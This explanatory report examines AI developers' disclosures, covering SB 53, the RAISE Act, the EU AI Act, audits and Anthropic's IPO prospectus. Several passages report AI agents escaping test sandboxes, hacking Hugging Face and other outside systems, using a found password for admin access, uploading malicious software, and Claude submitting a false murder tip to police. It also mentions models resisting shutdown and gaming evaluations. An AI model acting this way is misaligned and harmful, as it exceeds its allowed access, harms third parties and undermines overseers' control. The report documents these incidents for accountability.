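Some summaries of training data also appear to be missing, although European law now requires developers to publish one for each general-purpose model. AIAL, a research group in Ireland, found 39 summaries shortly after enforcement began in August 2026 and thought that 20 more were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). If its preliminary count is right, about a third of the required summaries did not exist or were too hard to find.

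### Reasons for withholding information

Developers give several reasons for leaving things out, and some are good. But they often use a reason that justifies one omission to defend others that it doesn't justify.

Security is a good reason to withhold working jailbreaks, answers to questions about weapons, and details that would help a thief copy the model. Google also argues that too much detail about training data could help someone poison it by planting material that makes the model misbehave. But companies can safely disclose some information, even about security. Eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index, including Google and Anthropic, described how they protect their models from theft. Publishing the number of user complaints would not help anyone attack a model either.

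Protecting trade secrets is the most common reason for withholding information. Anthropic's entry in the index uses the same sentence about protecting its competitive advantage and intellectual property for 27 of the 100 indicators. The argument is strong for training methods, model design and data mixture, which rivals could copy. It has some force for energy use, because a competitor could estimate computing power from electricity use, and Google says that such figures become revealing when combined. The argument has almost no force for the share of teenagers who receive bad advice, because publishing that figure might help a rival's advertising but would not help it build a better model.

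Developers keep quiet about training data because authors, newspapers and others have sued over the copying of their work. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case. Reporting a risk may also invite claims from people the product has harmed, and a company's lawyers can reasonably advise it not to discuss a particular death during a case. But the more likely a fact is to lead to a lawsuit, the more a shareholder needs to know it, so silence for this reason should lower investors' confidence. Publishing totals across all users would be less risky than describing single cases, although opposing lawyers could still use the totals.

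Some information is difficult or impossible for the developer to get. One company declined to take part in the index because its team was too busy. IBM and Writer have limited information about how people use their models, since their customers run them. Developers that rent computers may depend on the owner for energy figures, and one told Reuel and colleagues that some owners will not even disclose the postcode of the data centre. These are fair excuses for a small company but weaker ones for Google, which owns the computers it trains on. Google says it withholds environmental figures because the industry has no standard way of calculating them, but that is a reason to explain the method and give a range. OpenAI had no standard way of counting users in distress, yet it published an estimate and stated its doubts about it.

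In ten anonymous interviews with Reuel and colleagues, developers gave the frankest reasons for missing assessments. One said that companies leave out environmental figures because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said that bias was not a priority and that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay". The same developer said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help to sell the product, affect the company's business figures, or are required by regulation. Ten developers cannot represent the whole industry, but they had little to gain by inventing such motives.

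## What the law requires developers to disclose, to whom, and who checks it

California and the European Union now require the largest AI developers to publish certain documents and send others to officials, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. But lawmakers wrote these rules mainly with disasters in mind, and shareholders can read only some of the documents.

### California's SB 53

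Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on large developers, which together with their affiliates have yearly revenue of more than $500 million. A company's cheap model may fall below the computing threshold even if it has more users than the company's best one.

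SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to describe how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects the model from theft and how it manages the risk from models that its own staff use. The developer sets its own thresholds for deciding whether a model is dangerous. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

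The developer must also publish what SB 53 calls a "transparency report" when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Despite its name, this report covers one model and is closer to a model card than to the yearly reports from Google and Microsoft. Every frontier developer must give seven basic facts, including the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Developers can put all this in a model card or system card, so these cards now have some legal standing. But the summaries can be short, and the law does not require numbers.

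Developers must also send two documents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. One is a report on any "critical safety incident", due within 15 days of discovering it. If lives are in imminent danger, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The other document is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models, due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. California officials will therefore learn more about internal use, but the public won't.

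SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with the framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban extends beyond the documents that SB 53 requires, so it could in principle apply to what a board writes to shareholders.

Employees who work on the most serious risks can report concerns anonymously inside the company, and the developer must share these reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. Directors who receive the reports will find it hard to claim later that they didn't know about the concerns. But the requirement covers the developer's directors, who may not sit on the parent company's board if the developer is a subsidiary such as Google.

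A large developer that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect it. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, but the governor had already negotiated changes with lawmakers, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments brought it close to SB 53. According to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the two laws require identical frameworks and release reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way. Davis Polk (2026), another law firm, adds that developers will have to file disclosures with the state.

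New York is stricter about incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. It can also impose higher penalties for repeat violations, up to $3 million each, compared with up to $1 million for a first violation.

Companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers under the amended act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act would therefore not require an airline with a chatbot like Air Canada's to publish anything.

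Illinois followed in July 2026 with a similar law, SB 315. Its main duties start in 2028 and include a yearly audit by an outside firm, which neither California nor New York requires. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market, so their rules could in practice become a national standard, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS also sees agreement emerging around published safety frameworks and mentions further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

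### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act covers more models, because Article 53 applies to developers of general-purpose models whatever their revenue. They have to keep technical documentation for officials, give a shorter version to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models get some exemptions. AIAL, the Irish research group, could not find the training-data summary for about 20 models.

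Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out in more detail how to comply with the Act. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Meta refused to sign the same month. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

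The Code's most important document for assessing risk is the Safety and Security Model Report, which the developer sends to the AI Office before putting a model with systemic risk on the market. It covers the model's abilities, the risk tests and the safeguards. The developer also has to explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, how much margin for error it has left, and under what foreseeable conditions its reasoning would no longer hold. The public reports that Reed and colleagues examined did not describe those conditions.

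The main documents under the four laws are:

| Document | Trigger | Contents | Who sees it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (California; New York from 2027) | Yearly review, or a material change | Thresholds, safeguards, internal governance | Public, with redactions | California: $1 million per violation. New York: $1 million, then $3 million |
| Release report (California; New York from 2027) | New or substantially modified frontier model | Uses and restrictions; large developers add risk summaries | Public, with redactions | As above |
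| Incident report (California; New York from 2027) | Critical safety incident: 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | What happened and why it qualifies | State officials | As above |
| Internal-use summary (California) | Every three months, or another schedule | Catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models | State officials | $1 million per violation |
| Audit report (Illinois from 2028) | Yearly | Whether the developer complied | State officials; redacted summary for the public | $3 million per violation |
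| Technical documentation (EU) | Release, then kept current | Design, training, test results, energy use | Officials on request; shorter version for business customers | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Training-data summary (EU) | Release | Main sources of data | Public | As above |
| Safety and Security Model Report (EU Code) | Before release of a model with systemic risk | Risk tests, safeguards, reasons for going ahead | AI Office; public summary in some cases | As above, if the developer has broken the Act itself |
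| Serious incident report (EU) | Serious incident: 2 to 15 days under the Code | Cause, harm and response | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | As above |

The EU could fine a developer with a yearly turnover of $100 billion up to $3 billion. California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation, so it would have to prove 3,000 violations to collect as much.

### What only officials see

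Officials can obtain some of the figures that Wan and colleagues could not find. The AI Act requires technical documentation to include computing power and known or estimated energy use, and the AI Office has the right to request these figures, but shareholders do not.

Signatories of the Code have to publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove commercially sensitive information from it.

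California exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports to the authorities from its public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly report on incidents, but only with anonymous, combined information. A shareholder might learn that the state had reviewed five incidents without finding out which companies had them. Readers can at least tell when a published document has been redacted, because a developer that blacks out part of its framework has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. The developer also has to keep the full text for five years.

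There are good reasons to keep the details of incident reports confidential. The legislature said that releasing them could endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident. A company will probably also describe its failures more frankly if rivals and opposing lawyers cannot read the report. Publishing only a yearly count of incidents for each company would reveal much less, and shareholders could at least ask the board about it.

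### Harms outside the legal definitions

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

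Most of the harms that have led to lawsuits against AI developers fall outside this definition. If a chatbot's bad advice contributed to 1,000 deaths in a year, each after a separate conversation, the deaths would not count because no single incident would involve more than 50 people. Bad advice about self-harm is also not one of the three ways of causing harm that the definition covers. Biased decisions, false answers, invasions of privacy and copyright claims are outside it too. So is the theft of $25 million by fraudsters using an imitated voice, because the loss was one-fortieth of the damage required and the fraudsters were supervising the software.

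SB 53 also explicitly doesn't count a fall in the value of shares as property damage. This is sensible in a public safety law, since a company's shares can lose billions in value when nobody is hurt, but it confirms that lawmakers weren't trying to protect investors.

A serious AI incident can fall below the reporting threshold in California's SB 53. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face. According to the state's later complaint, about 700 agents took part over two and a half days. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the incident did not meet the threshold. Most kinds of critical safety incident require an injury, a death or a catastrophe. A model's deception of its developer can also qualify, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens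 outside a test designed to provoke it.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, now thinks California should have adopted his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. OpenAI also wants a stricter law and has asked California to require monitoring, during both training and testing, for model conduct that could breach other companies' systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

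The EU's definition of systemic risk is broader. It includes serious effects on public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole, if they arise from the abilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely. Signatories of the Code must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also consider whether their model poses others. The threshold for a serious incident is much lower than in California, because a single death can qualify, even if AI caused it only indirectly. A developer might therefore report a chatbot's part in one suicide to the AI Office without necessarily telling shareholders.

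Other laws cover some everyday harms. In the EU, examples include the Digital Services Act and rights assessments for some deployers. California's new law, SB 1119, requires operators of companion chatbots to undergo independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

### Complaints, lawsuits and investigations

SB 53 relies on developers to write sensible rules for themselves and on the state to catch violations. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends this approach, arguing that companies have most of the expertise, AI changes too fast for detailed rules, and companies' disclosures can help lawmakers write better laws later. But it also argues that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as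 a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) is harsher, arguing that the law contains no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex supports the critics. OpenAI says it clarified in the model's safety report when the disputed safeguards apply, according to Fortune. SB 53's good-faith exception protects honest statements about compliance but does not excuse failing to follow the framework. The outcome would therefore depend on the meaning of a framework that OpenAI wrote itself. A vague framework is harder to violate, so the law gives developers some reason to be vague.

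California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, reportedly under older law. The two claims concern unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, a court order to change OpenAI's practices and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges OpenAI assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. No court has ruled on these claims.

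In the suit, the state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, a figure that no system card contained. Not all of these incidents were cyberattacks, and they could range from trivial to serious. Bonta's office says it does not know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the complaint describes the company's answers to subpoenas as mostly public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages.

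OpenAI disputes this account. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), its spokesperson said that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. He also said that the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major laboratory has found. OpenAI has published more about this incident than the law seems to have required. But if a state that can issue subpoenas has trouble getting answers, a shareholder asking at an annual meeting is unlikely to get them.

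Other authorities are also using general consumer law. A coalition of state attorneys general demanded information from OpenAI about the breach, arguing that the company may have violated consumer protection and privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC reportedly wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

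The FTC is relying on its power over unfair or deceptive practices, which lets it act against a company that misleads consumers but does not create a general duty to publish risk assessments. This power can discourage disclosure when used alone, because a detailed claim about safeguards is easier to prove false than a vague one. It works better alongside a duty to publish, such as SB 53's. American developers mostly have no such duty for everyday harms such as false answers.

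The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale or use in the EU, withdraw them from the market, and impose fines. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly in December 2026 and otherwise in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had asked for information and was assessing the replies.

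The investigations would cover the Hugging Face hack and three break-ins by Anthropic's Claude. In the Claude cases, a testing partner had misconfigured the environment and given the model real internet access. The Commission wants to know how many incidents occurred, whether they affected European companies and how each developer has since changed its risk assessments, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). Shareholders would also want this information, but the replies that arrived on 24 November went to the Commission.

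Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not apply to models still in testing. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. If the courts decide that the rules do not apply even then, the EU may have no more authority over some testing accidents than California has under SB 53.

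### Self-reports, outside tests and audits

Investors are used to assurance, which is an independent party's opinion, given under a stated standard, that a report is accurate. Auditors give one on a company's accounts every year. Model cards, system cards and transparency reports usually come without one, although many mention outside experts.

Most of a system card is self-reported, meaning that the company chooses the tests, runs them and writes up the results. The company may be honest, but the reader has to trust its decisions about what to leave out.

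Testing by invited outsiders is better evidence because the developer doesn't run the tests and the testers may publish an unwelcome result. But the developer usually decides which version they see, for how long and with what access. Apollo Research, for example, had only three days with GPT-6 Astra, and its conclusions cover its own tests, not the rest of the model card. SB 53 does not require developers to invite outside testers.

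An auditor would ask to see the records behind the company's claims. Google's auditor could check what counted as one of the 350 red-team exercises and sample them to find out whether Google had fixed the serious flaws before launch. Microsoft's auditor could count the generated images that reviewers had judged potentially harmful. The auditor would then sign an opinion and take responsibility for it.

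California has begun to define what such an auditor must do, with two laws that Newsom signed in September 2026. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, said the industry could not be left to "grade its own homework". Her law, AB 1405, concerns audits of a company's compliance with state law. Auditors may not check their own earlier work or have an interest that would impair their objectivity. Their reports must cover the audit's scope, results and limitations, any remedies for deficiencies, and whether the company followed its own safety standards. The other law, SB 813, creates a voluntary state credential for auditors with expertise in AI risk.

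Neither law requires AI developers to have an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). They offer an incentive instead. If someone sues a company over harm from a model, the court may treat an audit under SB 813 as relevant but not conclusive. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law does not require them.

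A company can pass a compliance audit even if its framework is weak. If a developer promises only to "consider" extra safeguards, the auditor can confirm that it considered them. Investors need to know whether the auditor judged the framework itself or only the company's compliance with it.

### Compulsory and voluntary audits

Illinois has gone furthest by requiring yearly audits. TechNet, an industry group, objected that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the House, answered that small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could do the work, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. That answers who could do the audits, but not what standard they should apply. TechNet's objection is serious because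 two competent auditors could read OpenAI's "ambiguous" framework and reach opposite conclusions. It is also a reason to write the standard before 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill despite the audits.

The federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). According to the first of Mondaq's two articles, the federal vision that executives endorsed that month favours self-regulation over government oversight. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

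The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. This need not matter if the auditors spend January preparing, but they cannot give a meaningful opinion until the standards exist. Amazon and Microsoft are not among the six, though their shareholders have the same interest in the subject. Because the commitments are voluntary, a company that abandons them would mainly risk embarrassment, unless its statements about them had misled someone.

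Some proposals would give auditors much more access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) suggests four levels of assurance, ranging from an audit of particular systems over a limited time to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Under this scheme, a shareholder could at least tell a brief review from a thorough one. In California, Newsom ordered officials to study whether to place independent verifiers inside frontier AI companies to check their frameworks, release reports and risk assessments. The officials were also to consider extending incident reports to cases where a developer loses control of a model, as in the Hugging Face hack. Their recommendations were due by 16 November 2026.

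### Whether the results will be public

Only Illinois has clearly required developers to make any part of their audits public. They will have to publish a redacted summary of each audit, while the state's emergency agency and the Attorney General receive the full report, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). The first summaries cannot appear before 2028. Shareholders would learn little from a summary if the auditor's conclusion were redacted.

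California's new rules mainly cover auditors, who must keep their reports for at least ten years. Auditors with the state credential must also report yearly on their methods and funding. Mondaq does not mention any requirement that the audited company publish the findings. Neither of the two deadlines in the White House accord concerns publication.

Companies could publish the essentials of an audit without giving away secrets: the auditor's name, the standard, the period and products covered, the opinion, and the number of serious deficiencies still open. Mondaq advises investors to ask similar questions in due diligence (the checks before a large investment), and to follow up if there has been no audit. This advice suits a fund negotiating for a stake in a private AI company, because the fund can refuse to invest until it has seen the report. Someone who owns a few hundred Alphabet shares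 has no such leverage and will see only what the company chooses to publish or is legally required to publish.

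## What securities filings say about AI risk

A small Alphabet shareholder can read the company's public securities filings as easily as a large fund can. Companies also face heavier liability for errors in filings than in model cards. But the law mostly requires companies to disclose only "material" facts, and courts developed that test in cases about mergers, where the deal was uncertain but fairly likely and its price was roughly known.

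### What counts as material

The US Supreme Court defined "material" in TSC Industries v. Northway (1976), a dispute over a proxy statement that asked shareholders to approve a takeover. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. A lower court had counted any fact that a shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court thought this test was too broad because managers afraid of being sued would bury shareholders in trivial information.

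Basic v. Levinson (1988) extended the test to people who buy and sell shares, and to events that may never happen. Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, although it was. Shareholders who sold before the merger missed the higher price and sued. The company argued that talks become material only once the two sides agree on price and structure. The court disagreed and held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on its probability and its magnitude. A merger matters so much to a small company that even a modest chance of one can be material.

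### An unlikely, very large loss

The Basic test is hard to apply when nobody knows the probability. Suppose that an AI developer is worth $1 trillion, and that a catastrophe caused by its models would make the shares worthless. If the chance of this is one in 100,000 a year, the expected loss to shareholders is:

$1,000,000,000,000 × 1/100,000 = $10 million a year

If the chance is 1% a year, the expected loss is:

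$1,000,000,000,000 × 1/100 = $10 billion a year

A trillion-dollar company could ignore the smaller figure, but any investor would want to know about the larger one. No such catastrophe has happened, so there is no record to help choose between them. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the probability that AI could kill humans within the next decade above 10%. Spread evenly over ten years, that is about 1% a year. His estimate concerns AI in general, and many people would put the figure far lower, so lawyers could disagree in good faith about whether the risk is material.

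Materiality to shareholders also does not reflect the full size of a disaster, because shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth. A disaster that costs the public $1 trillion and one that costs $50 trillion both leave the company's share price at zero, so they are equally material to its shareholders. thezvi jokes that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically. A lawyer could argue from this that extinction is immaterial, since it gives an investor no reason to prefer one investment to another. The argument fails for smaller catastrophes, which could ruin one developer while the rest of the market recovered.

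In practice, companies include the warning because a paragraph is easy to add and leaving it out could lead to a lawsuit. Business journalists tried drafting such a warning themselves in Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), published while Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares.

### Annual reports, prospectuses and liability

A company listed in the United States files an annual report on Form 10-K, with quarterly updates. A company selling shares to the public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO), files a registration statement on Form S-1, whose main part is the prospectus. SEC rules require risk factors in both the 10-K and the S-1. The company must explain what makes the investment speculative or risky, put risks that any company might face at the end, and add a summary if the section is longer than 15 pages. It does not have to estimate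 how likely each risk is or what it would cost. SEC staff have also often asked companies to remove reassuring remarks about safeguards from this section so that they do not weaken the warnings, which makes risk factors a poor source of information about whether the safeguards work.

An investor who loses money because of a false statement has a much easier case if the statement was in a prospectus:

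| | Prospectus | Annual report | Model card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main legal basis | Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 | Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general rule against fraud | Rule 10b-5 |
| What the investor must prove about the company's state of mind | Nothing | Intent to deceive, or serious recklessness | Intent to deceive, or serious recklessness |
| Further hurdles | Few, for those who can trace their shares to the offering | Reliance on the statement, and a loss that it caused | The same, and a link between the card and trading in the shares |

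Under Section 11 a company cannot defend itself by showing that it made an honest mistake. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can escape liability, but they have to show that they investigated with reasonable care, so many people check a prospectus before it appears. A false safety score in a model card could also support a claim under Rule 10b-5. The investor would have to show that someone at the company lied or was reckless, and that the market took notice of a table written for engineers. (Consumers and state officials have other routes, such as the consumer law behind California's suit against OpenAI.)

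In Macquarie v. Moab (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue a company under Rule 10b-5's ban on misleading statements for leaving something out, unless the omission makes another statement misleading. Section 11 is stricter and also covers the omission of facts that the rules required in the registration statement. Congress protects listed companies' honest forecasts if they come with meaningful warnings, but not in IPOs. Anthropic therefore had strong legal reasons to warn investors about almost everything when it filed to go public.

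### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft to the SEC on 1 June and filed publicly on 26 October. In the public filing, 93 of the 335 pages contain risk factors, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The comparable section in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI, took up 38 pages. Wang and Soni, who saw Anthropic's earlier draft, counted roughly 80 pages of risks out of 261, and 48 pages describing the business.

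Risk disclosures take up about 28% of the public filing, 31% of the draft and 14% of SpaceX's filing, whose main text they put at 277 pages. Anthropic added pages about risk after the draft, but their share of the document fell slightly. Anthropic wrote more about its risks than SpaceX did, which doesn't show that its AI is more dangerous than xAI's. Repetition also raises page counts. thezvi, who read the filing closely, found a good deal of boilerplate and many points made several times.

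Three of the warnings concern hazards that system cards also cover. Anthropic tells investors that criminals or governments could misuse its models for weapons, cyberattacks and surveillance, and that its safeguards could fail to stop them. It warns that models could resist shutdown. Because its models now contribute to its research, it also warns that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

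In the draft, Anthropic was unusually direct about the limits of testing. It wrote that models' possible awareness of its evaluations "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Investors who had seen only the test scores in a system card would have needed this disclosure to interpret them.

Anthropic also warns that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole industry, may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. If so, shareholders would bear losses that in most industries an insurer would share.

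Readers differ on how frank Anthropic's prospectus is, but their views are compatible. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic is asking investors to fund increasingly autonomous AI while conceding that safety measures may not keep up. thezvi thinks Anthropic plays the danger down "quite a lot", mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating misalignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. The prospectus does warn of extinction, which is rare in such a document, but it doesn't show how seriously some of Anthropic's own researchers take the possibility.

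### Company-specific facts and general warnings

A simple way to sort risk factors is to ask whether a competitor could print the same sentence without changing a word. If it could, the sentence says little about the company that wrote it. Anthropic's prospectus contains both kinds, often on the same subject:

| Subject | Fact about Anthropic | General warning |
|---|---|---|
| Agents exceeding their task | Four models got into real outside systems during tests, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours | Agents could delete data or complete payments before anyone can intervene |
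| Misuse | In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code against roughly 30 targets | Criminals could use models to develop weapons |
| Theft of models | Anthropic delayed training a new base model for more than a month to strengthen security | Hackers or employees could steal trade secrets |
| Government action | In June 2026 US export restrictions led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers | Similar restrictions could follow |

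The facts are much more useful. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, one of the four models found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system, changed settings and read someone's personal data. An investor can ask what Anthropic has since done about each of these steps. In the misuse case, NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that a limited number of the intrusions succeeded, so the prospectus also gives some evidence of how a control performed.

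The delay to training shows how much time a precaution took. Anthropic warns that such pauses can delay revenue and let competitors get ahead, but a shareholder would need to know the lost revenue to judge the financial effect. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that in February the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and the defence department designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic told investors that it "may experience material revenue losses" from these events but did not estimate the amount.

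Anthropic's spending on prevention is just as hard to determine. Wang and Soni found no figure for safety research in the draft. Anthropic had said separately that safety work used about 6% of its research computing in one sample week in July. Investors can't turn that into a yearly budget, because the week may have been unusual and the figure leaves out salaries.

### Alphabet's annual report

Alphabet has far less reason to go into detail. Its annual report covers advertising, cloud computing, antitrust cases and much else, and AI takes up a small part of the risk factors. In the report for 2024, Alphabet warned that unintended uses or consequences of its AI tools might harm human rights, privacy and employment, lead to lawsuits and damage its reputation. This warning is general enough to apply to almost any AI company. Alphabet did not disclose the rate of false answers in AI Overviews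 or the number of people harmed.

Size explains part of the difference. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* puts Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion, so a $375 million verdict like the one against Meta would equal about 2.3% of it. Alphabet took in about $350 billion in 2024, so the same verdict would have been about 0.2% of its revenue for an average half-year. The people harmed would be just as badly off, but the larger company, which usually reaches more people, can more easily conclude that the loss is immaterial.

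### One event in three documents

On the night of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its job was to invent and carry out example tasks for randomly chosen web pages. On a page about a homicide, it filled in the witness form and claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near a street the page named. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the page described no suspect.

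Anthropic had instructed Claude not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited it from submitting forms. Based on the transcript, Anthropic judged that Claude was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, but said further analysis might change its view. The police pointed out that the result still presented made-up information as coming from someone who knew something about a killing.

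Claude sent a false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia murder, but nobody acted on it because it was marked as spam. According to the police department's account in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The department called the delay unacceptable.

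A shareholder following Anthropic's documents could have learned this much at each stage:

| Date | Document | What a reader could learn |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | System card for Claude Haiku 4.5 | How the model did in safety tests, including some of its behaviour as an agent |
| 30 July 2026 | Report on three security incidents | Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations |
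| 31 August 2026 | Account of new controls | Anthropic had built a tool to block escapes and had searched recent tests for more |
| September 2026 | Follow-up report | A fourth incident |
| 9 October 2026 | Report on unintended actions | The false tip, and other actions on real websites |
| 26 October 2026 | Prospectus | The four security incidents as facts, with warnings about agents in general |

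Anthropic published the system card nine months before the tip, so the card could not have covered the event. It included tests of how safely the model behaved when working autonomously. But such tests cover only the situations that testers think of, and neither the testers nor the people who wrote the July instructions seem to have thought of a witness form.

The summer reports described more dangerous conduct. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, after finding signs that Claude might have reached the internet. The earliest incidents dated from April, before the company submitted its draft prospectus. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the tests were connected to the internet by mistake, and one model uploaded a malicious software package to a public library while another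 attacked a real company's website in four runs.

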